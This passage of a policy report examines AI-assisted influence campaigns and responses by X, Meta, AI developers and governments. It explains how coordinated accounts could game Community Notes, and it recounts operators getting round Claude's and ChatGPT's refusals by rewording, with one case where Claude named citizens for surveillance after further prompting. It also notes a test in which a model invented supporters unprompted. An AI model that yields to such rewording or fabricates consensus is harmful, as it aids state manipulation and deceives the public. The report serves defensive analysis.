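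Human Rights Watch is concerned about cases where X gets the country right. Exiles and dissidents may not want a hostile government to know which country they are in, and X had not previously published this. Many of them use a VPN for that reason, so the warning about location-masking tools groups them with people who have something to hide from readers. The feature gives investigators a useful clue about foreign personas, but it would not help against the railway contractor if the work took place in the country where the railway was planned.

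### Limiting reach without removing posts

A platform can leave a post up and show it to fewer people. X's rules allow it to filter a bot's posts from search results, and its ranking formula already moves a post down for viewers who are predicted to report it. Wrongly limiting a post's reach does less damage than wrongly suspending an account, so the platform can act on weaker evidence. But the people affected may never find out. A campaigner whose posts suddenly reach half as many readers can't easily tell whether X has restricted her or people have lost interest, and she can't appeal against a restriction she doesn't know about.

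A platform can limit the reach of fake accounts without identifying them by changing how it ranks posts. If it gave less weight to predicted replies and more to what users say they want to see, an operator would gain less by provoking arguments. The ranking experiments on X showed that such changes can make feeds less hostile, but they did not test whether fake accounts lost more reach than real ones. A fake account that posts calmly and has real followers would probably lose very little reach.

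A platform could also look for agreement between people who usually disagree. X does this to decide which corrections to display under posts, but not to rank its main feed.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes lets volunteers write a short correction or explanation for a misleading post, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a model to all the ratings, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe as follows:

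predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

The first term, μ, is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The user intercept is high for people who rate generously. The two factors represent viewpoint, and their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for these other terms. X displays a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

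The software starts with the ratings and searches for the numbers that predict them with the smallest total of squared errors plus a penalty for large values. Users who tend to agree with each other end up with similar factors, even though no one labels them as left or right.

Suppose a persona posts that trains killed 40 cows last year, and volunteers propose two notes, one that links to the official accident records and one that calls the farmers liars. Suppose also that μ is 0.2, every user intercept is 0, commuters have a factor of −1 and farmers have a factor of +1.

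| | Accident records | "The farmers are liars" |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note factor | 0 | −0.4 |
| Predicted rating by a commuter | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Predicted rating by a farmer | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Average rating by 90 commuters and 10 farmers | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Is the intercept above 0.40? | Yes | No |

The insult would win a simple vote because most of the raters are commuters. The model attributes much of its support to their shared viewpoint, so the insult's intercept stays below the threshold. Ratings from a thousand more commuters wouldn't raise it much. This is a real obstacle for an operator whose fake accounts all rate the same way.

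However, X's model has only one factor per user, which captures the main division among raters. That division may be unrelated to railways. Two people from opposite political parties who both own land along the route would count as a diverse pair, even though they have the same interest in the dispute.

### How often notes appear, and how late

X published 8.3% of proposed Community Notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). By the time a note appeared, most people who would see the post had already seen it. In one study the paper cites, 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it to users. The share of notes published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

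Researchers disagree about how well published notes work. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's sister company xAI, cite studies in which notes reduced the spread of misinformation and increased trust in fact-checking. Truong and colleagues cite some similar evidence but call the consensus weak, especially for the first hours after a post appears and for posts by influential users. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a note can reduce sharing after it appears but make little difference to a post's total audience if it appears a day late.

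In 2025 X also began letting AI programs propose notes, which people still rate. An AI can draft a note within minutes, so this could help with posts that no volunteer has time to research. But getting enough ratings and agreement is a bigger problem than a shortage of drafts. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 1.63 million of 1.85 million notes were still waiting for one or the other, and more drafts would spread the same volunteers' attention more thinly.

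Making better use of each rating looks more promising. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose judgements track a note's quality after the model has accounted for viewpoint. In tests on high-traffic notes from before the 2024 US election, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. If ratings arrived at a steady pace, the wait would shorten by the same proportion, though many notes would still come too late.

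Community Notes are also of limited use against campaigns built on true stories. A volunteer could correct the invented story about Zelenskyy's wife and the Cartier jewellery. But the Chinese accounts that complained about electricity prices linked to accurate reports, and a rater can't check who runs the accounts.

### Raters under one operator's control

Besides trying to avoid Community Notes, an operator could try to manipulate it by getting a misleading note published or keeping an accurate one hidden.

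Selvam and colleagues studied the first possibility. The model infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so accounts under one control could create a synthetic consensus by appearing to hold opposing views and then agreeing on a note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% would have needed fewer than ten ratings from such accounts to pass the threshold. The researchers tested only the core model. X's full system also looks for groups of raters who act together and waits for more ratings before settling a note's status. The team also developed defences that X has since adopted. X employees have an interest in presenting their system as fixable, but they also published a serious weakness in it, and outsiders can check the work because X releases the code and ratings.

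Truong and colleagues studied the second possibility by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Even when every rater was honest, the system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under realistic conditions. It broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they could see were helpful. X's filter for unreliable raters then stopped working because these raters had shifted the consensus it used as a standard. When bad raters targeted only notes with a particular leaning, they could suppress helpful ones while making up just 5% to 20% of all raters.

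In the simulation, 12% of raters was about 1,290 accounts. An operator would need far more to reach 12% of all raters on X, so a general breakdown is unlikely. Suppressing notes on one obscure subject with few regular raters is more plausible. Hiding a note is also easier than publishing one in one important respect, because most notes already fail without interference.

Stronger defences can harm honest users here too. If farmers all rate notes about the railway and honestly agree about most of them, the software may classify them as a coordinated group. If X then discounts their ratings, accurate notes that depend on their knowledge could remain hidden.

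### What X removes

X's Authenticity policy prohibits fake accounts and manipulation of the platform, and suspension is its main penalty. The published totals are enormous.

| Period | Accounts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | Suspended for spam | 464 million |
| January–June 2024 | Suspended for other reasons | 5.3 million |
| All of 2024 | Suspended for manipulation and spam | 800 million |
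| July 2026 | AI chatbots removed in a drive against automated replies | 42,000 |
| August 2026 | Suspected Chinese bot farm | About 200,000 |

The half-year figures come from X's first transparency report under Elon Musk, summarised by Fortune (2024). *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that an X executive gave British MPs the annual total and named Russia as the most active manipulator of the site, followed by Iran and China. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) covers the July removals.

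These totals don't show how well X limits fake accounts, because they rise both when X catches a larger share of them and when operators create more. An operator who opens a new account each time X suspends the last one could add hundreds to the total without reaching a reader. Hutchinson notes that various reports have found that the bot problem has worsened under Musk, who had promised to defeat the bots "or die trying". X has also launched its own Grok bot accounts, which may put more bots in people's replies.

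The experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gives a better idea of X's success rate because the researchers knew in advance which activity was fake. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments, views and shares for their own posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered these reactions and checked five weeks later which still existed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
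|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

X did much better than most of its rivals at removing fake engagement, and it has improved. After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement on X was still there, compared with 62% in 2024 and 83% in 2021. But most posts on X are forgotten within days, so four weeks is a long time for fake engagement to stay up. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake engagement in place, so removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its engagement.

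The accounts in this test sold cheap reactions to nonpolitical posts. A persona that has spent months talking to real people is probably harder to catch, and the 82% figure shouldn't be applied to it. X also published no enforcement updates during the experiment, so outsiders couldn't compare the results with the company's own.

### What Doppelganger did next

Removal can also fail because the operators come back. Meta writes in its August report, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Its main example among influence operations is Doppelganger.

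Meta first reported on this Russian campaign in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, has also become increasingly involved. The campaign relies on volume, so it keeps replacing its many websites that imitate real ones and tries to place material on as many platforms as it can. On Meta's platforms, it buys adverts that show a short text over a picture, without a link or any attempt to win followers. Meta says it usually blocks these adverts before anyone sees them.

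The operators kept running the adverts but also started smaller campaigns that worked differently. One posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine, and about 1,300 accounts followed its Pages. Another supported a pro-Russian party in Armenia and had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. A third ran opinion surveys in Moldova and the US and had about 8,000 followers on Facebook and 900 on Instagram.

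Meta argues that steady pressure forces the operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality of their work and reduces its reach. The pressure clearly does force them to change, but these campaigns are weak evidence that quality or reach suffers as a result. The original adverts built no audience, whereas the newer campaigns attracted up to 30,000 followers in total, some of whom may be fake or counted twice. Meta also describes the newer campaigns as having more varied material and more flexible targeting. Blocking the crude version may have pushed the operators towards slightly more effective methods.

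The adverts would almost certainly have reached more people if they had been left to run. Removal also harms some operators much more than others. Doppelganger needs an account only long enough to place its adverts, and accounts are cheap. The Armenian campaign had to find followers, and it lost them when Meta removed its accounts. An AI swarm that spent a year gaining a community's trust would have even more to lose, provided the platform found it before it achieved its aim.

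## What AI developers and governments can do

AI developers can sometimes stop a campaign before it has any accounts for a platform to remove, because operators who use a commercial model type their plans, targets and drafts into the developer's system. Governments can impose fines, prosecute and gather intelligence, but most of their rules work best on companies with offices and assets, and covert operators abroad can usually keep theirs out of reach.

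### Refusals that held and refusals that gave way

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan included posing as foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians, and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

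The refusal held, but the operators got their memes elsewhere and ran the campaign anyway. They still found no audience, so the refusal probably wasn't why the campaign did badly. Most of the posts that OpenAI found on X had no reactions, and the user acknowledged in a report that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. The user's paperwork helped investigators more than the refusal did, because it included a hashtag that OpenAI could search for.

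Operators got around other refusals by rewording their requests. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Claude refusing to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have sent security forces after them. The operator made the accusations through anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the same operator scoring journalists on their politics, the operator kept the criterion but gave it a neutral name. Staff at BBS, the company behind the Malaysian platform, negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of their dossiers as political defamation.

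The most serious failure was in a Chinese surveillance case. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Models seem to refuse most reliably when the request is obviously harmful, as when another Chinese operator asked Claude to help with covert interrogation. They are least reliable when the task looks ordinary. One operator in Kenya asked for batches of 50 tweets praising a minister, and used the same method to advertise shops. A press officer might reasonably want 50 draft tweets too, and the request alone doesn't show that the tweets will be posted under false names, so a model that refused every such request would also refuse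 honest campaigners.

### Bans and shared evidence

Developers therefore also look across many requests for behavioural signatures, which are combinations of habits that identify an operator even from a new account. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, so losing one would hardly have mattered, but a single program sent the requests in the same fixed batches each time. Anthropic expects this operator to return and has built detection around such habits.

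Blocking whole countries is less effective. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators in all three countries used VPNs to get access, including Iranians who repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

Companies also exchange indicators, such as web domains and account names, that others can search for. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender, and the one in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. Sharing indicators helps because an operator banned by one company can move to another. It also spreads mistakes, since if one developer wrongly flags a person, others may suspect them too.

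All of this depends on developers examining what their customers write. Developers who can spot a propagandist this way can also read a dissident's private drafts, which is one reason some honest users prefer models they can run themselves.

### Whether to restrict open-weight models

A developer cannot refuse requests or ban accounts when people run its open-weight model on their own computers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may let people remove any safeguards. Operators already use open-weight models. OpenAI's Chinese user described a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally. The agents in the Iranian campaign also ran on Chinese open-weight models.

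Supporters of restrictions can point out that nobody can recall a model after release, so the last chance to intervene is beforehand. Running a model privately also removes the kind of evidence that exposed the campaign against Takaichi. Operators may not need the largest models, since Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

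But these open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and people around the world have already downloaded them. A US or EU ban on future releases would leave operators with today's models, which write good enough posts. It would also burden people with no connection to propaganda, including researchers. The University of Southern California team could study coordination among agents because it had an open-weight model to run.

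A restriction would also target the writing of posts, which seldom limits a campaign. In one Russian operation, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed got 57, from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to follower counts. Without the model, these operators would have needed some more time to write the tweets, but they would have had the same followers.

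Google DeepMind's framework allows the release of model weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. It also treats a model as adding little risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This second rule is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. According to the framework, its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

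On present evidence, influence operations alone are a weak reason to restrict open-weight models. The campaigns have had little measurable effect, and a restriction would not stop most of the people running them. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may be a stronger reason. Testing how manipulative a model is before releasing it would be much less burdensome than a ban, and platforms would at least know what to expect.

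### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a new model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In version 3.1, from April 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to document why the remaining risk was acceptable. It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of the model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The company calls the threshold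 exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

In the experiments where Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal, Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether a model can change people's minds and how often it uses manipulative tactics. These tests suit a threshold for manipulation in conversations, but a swarm can create synthetic consensus with short posts from a model far below that threshold. The company also judges its own models. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises its limited external accountability.

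OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet these criteria. Propaganda probably fails the last two criteria because it is old and usually works slowly. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

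Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the wider changes to the framework, with some praising its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion is partly a problem for society to address, but argued that OpenAI was still responsible.

New legal requirements in California and the EU then led OpenAI to address manipulation again. In May 2026, it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

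*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the older framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring is good when a customer runs the campaign, since often only the customer's use of the model reveals the intent. The argument is weaker when a model manipulates people without being asked. In the British test, Claude Mythos 5 invented supporters for its malicious code although its operator had no plan to deceive anyone, so there was no suspicious customer to find. A test before release might reveal a model's tendency to do this.

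### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains that these platforms must assess systemic risks, including coordinated inauthentic behaviour, every year and give vetted researchers access to data. They must also reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

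On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid check mark misled users about which accounts the company had verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last finding matters most for detecting bots. The decision did not settle whether X does enough to counter information manipulation, a question the Commission had been investigating since 2023.

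American officials called the fine an attack on free speech, and later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to X's ranking system, including the switch to one based on Grok. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February.

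The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. It also requires anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

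These duties can legally cover an operator in Tehran whose posts reach readers in Paris, but a regulator would first have to find the operator. Someone who is already lying to readers about much else is also unlikely to disclose the use of AI.

### American law

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators comply if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot, and platforms have no duties under the law. A campaign against a railway would fall outside it unless the campaign tried to influence a vote. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't cover a person who pastes ChatGPT's comments into a fake account.

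Even this law faces a challenge. The Regulatory Review reports that the US Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to contest state AI laws, among which the Review includes bot disclosure laws. In March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The Federal Election Commission can do little about foreign campaigns, because its authority over misrepresentation covers only candidates and their agents, not foreign governments or private firms abroad.

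The Justice Department has used sanctions and money-laundering laws against foreign bot operations, and has charged foreign operatives under the law on foreign agents. These laws are more likely to affect a covert operator than any disclosure rule. The Regulatory Review article that reports these cases goes slightly too far in calling state disclosure laws the only domestic legal check on automated political accounts.

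| Law | Whom it binds | Would a covert foreign operator feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, above all the largest | Only indirectly, if platforms remove more accounts or researchers find more |
| AI Act transparency duties | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Hardly, though marks on commercial models' output might help investigators |
| California's bot law | People who use undisclosed bots to sell or to influence votes | Hardly, unless the operator has people or money in California |
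| US sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws | Anyone within reach of US jurisdiction, including some foreigners | Sometimes, through seized domains, frozen money or criminal charges |

Congress could pass a broader law, but the US Constitution protects anonymous political speech. A rule requiring everyone who runs a political account to prove their identity would expose whistleblowers as well as trolls. The Regulatory Review therefore favours duties on platforms over rules about content. Such duties would be easier to enforce because regulators can identify and locate X.

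### The closure of federal units

Someone has to find foreign operators before any law can affect them. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back the main federal offices that looked for them. It disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on this.

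The argument for closing government offices that look for foreign propaganda is that their officials soon end up judging Americans' opinions, because foreign accounts copy what Americans already think. A platform may also find it hard to ignore a message from the FBI about a post, even if it is only a suggestion. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence and censor Americans. The Supreme Court considered similar complaints in *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024, but ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

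The security argument is that governments can see things companies cannot, such as intercepted messages and payments between a ministry and a contractor. For example, the Justice Department traced the Meliorator accounts to Russian state media, which X could not easily have done from the posts. An informatics professor at Indiana University argues in Stuff that the government dismantled these programmes and cut research funding just as platforms were relaxing moderation and AI models were improving. Researchers in his field benefit from that funding, but the loss of data he describes is real.

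The intelligence agencies evidently still collect some information, since US officials described the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns to the New York Times in September 2026. But the public couldn't check their warning because the officials spoke anonymously. A published report would have been better for both security and free speech.

A narrower office could address much of the objection. It could publish evidence about who controls foreign accounts but be barred by law from asking platforms to remove Americans' posts. It might still choose what to publish for political reasons, especially before an election, so it would need oversight from both parties.

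The Indiana professor also wants platforms to stop paying for fake engagement. This would discourage people who pose as American voters to earn money from X, but not operators paid by a government.

### The proposal that the United States use agents itself

In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Yayboke accepts that defence against foreign campaigns is critical, but argues that the United States makes too little use of AI for offence and should use AI agents to influence foreign audiences. The agents would find out which sources people in a target country read, track what those people discuss and suggest when to release a message, and they could also write the message. The commentary discloses that Yayboke is both a CSIS fellow and the chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI.

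He proposes that the government not use the agents at home, that people control them at multiple points, and that their content never encourage or excuse harm to civilians. But he writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets that don't restrain themselves, and he doesn't require the agents to say whom they work for.

The ban on domestic use would be hard to keep on X, where a post aimed at a foreign audience can reach Americans within minutes. Even well-intended campaigns may harm civilians. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake accounts to disparage China's vaccine in the Philippines during the COVID-19 pandemic. If another such campaign were exposed, Russia or China could more easily dismiss American complaints about their own.

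The benefits are also doubtful, because Yayboke offers no evidence that agents would change foreign opinion, and covert campaigns by other governments have mostly failed to attract an audience. Much of what he proposes doesn't require deception. American diplomats and broadcasters could use agents to learn what worries people in another country, then respond under their own names.
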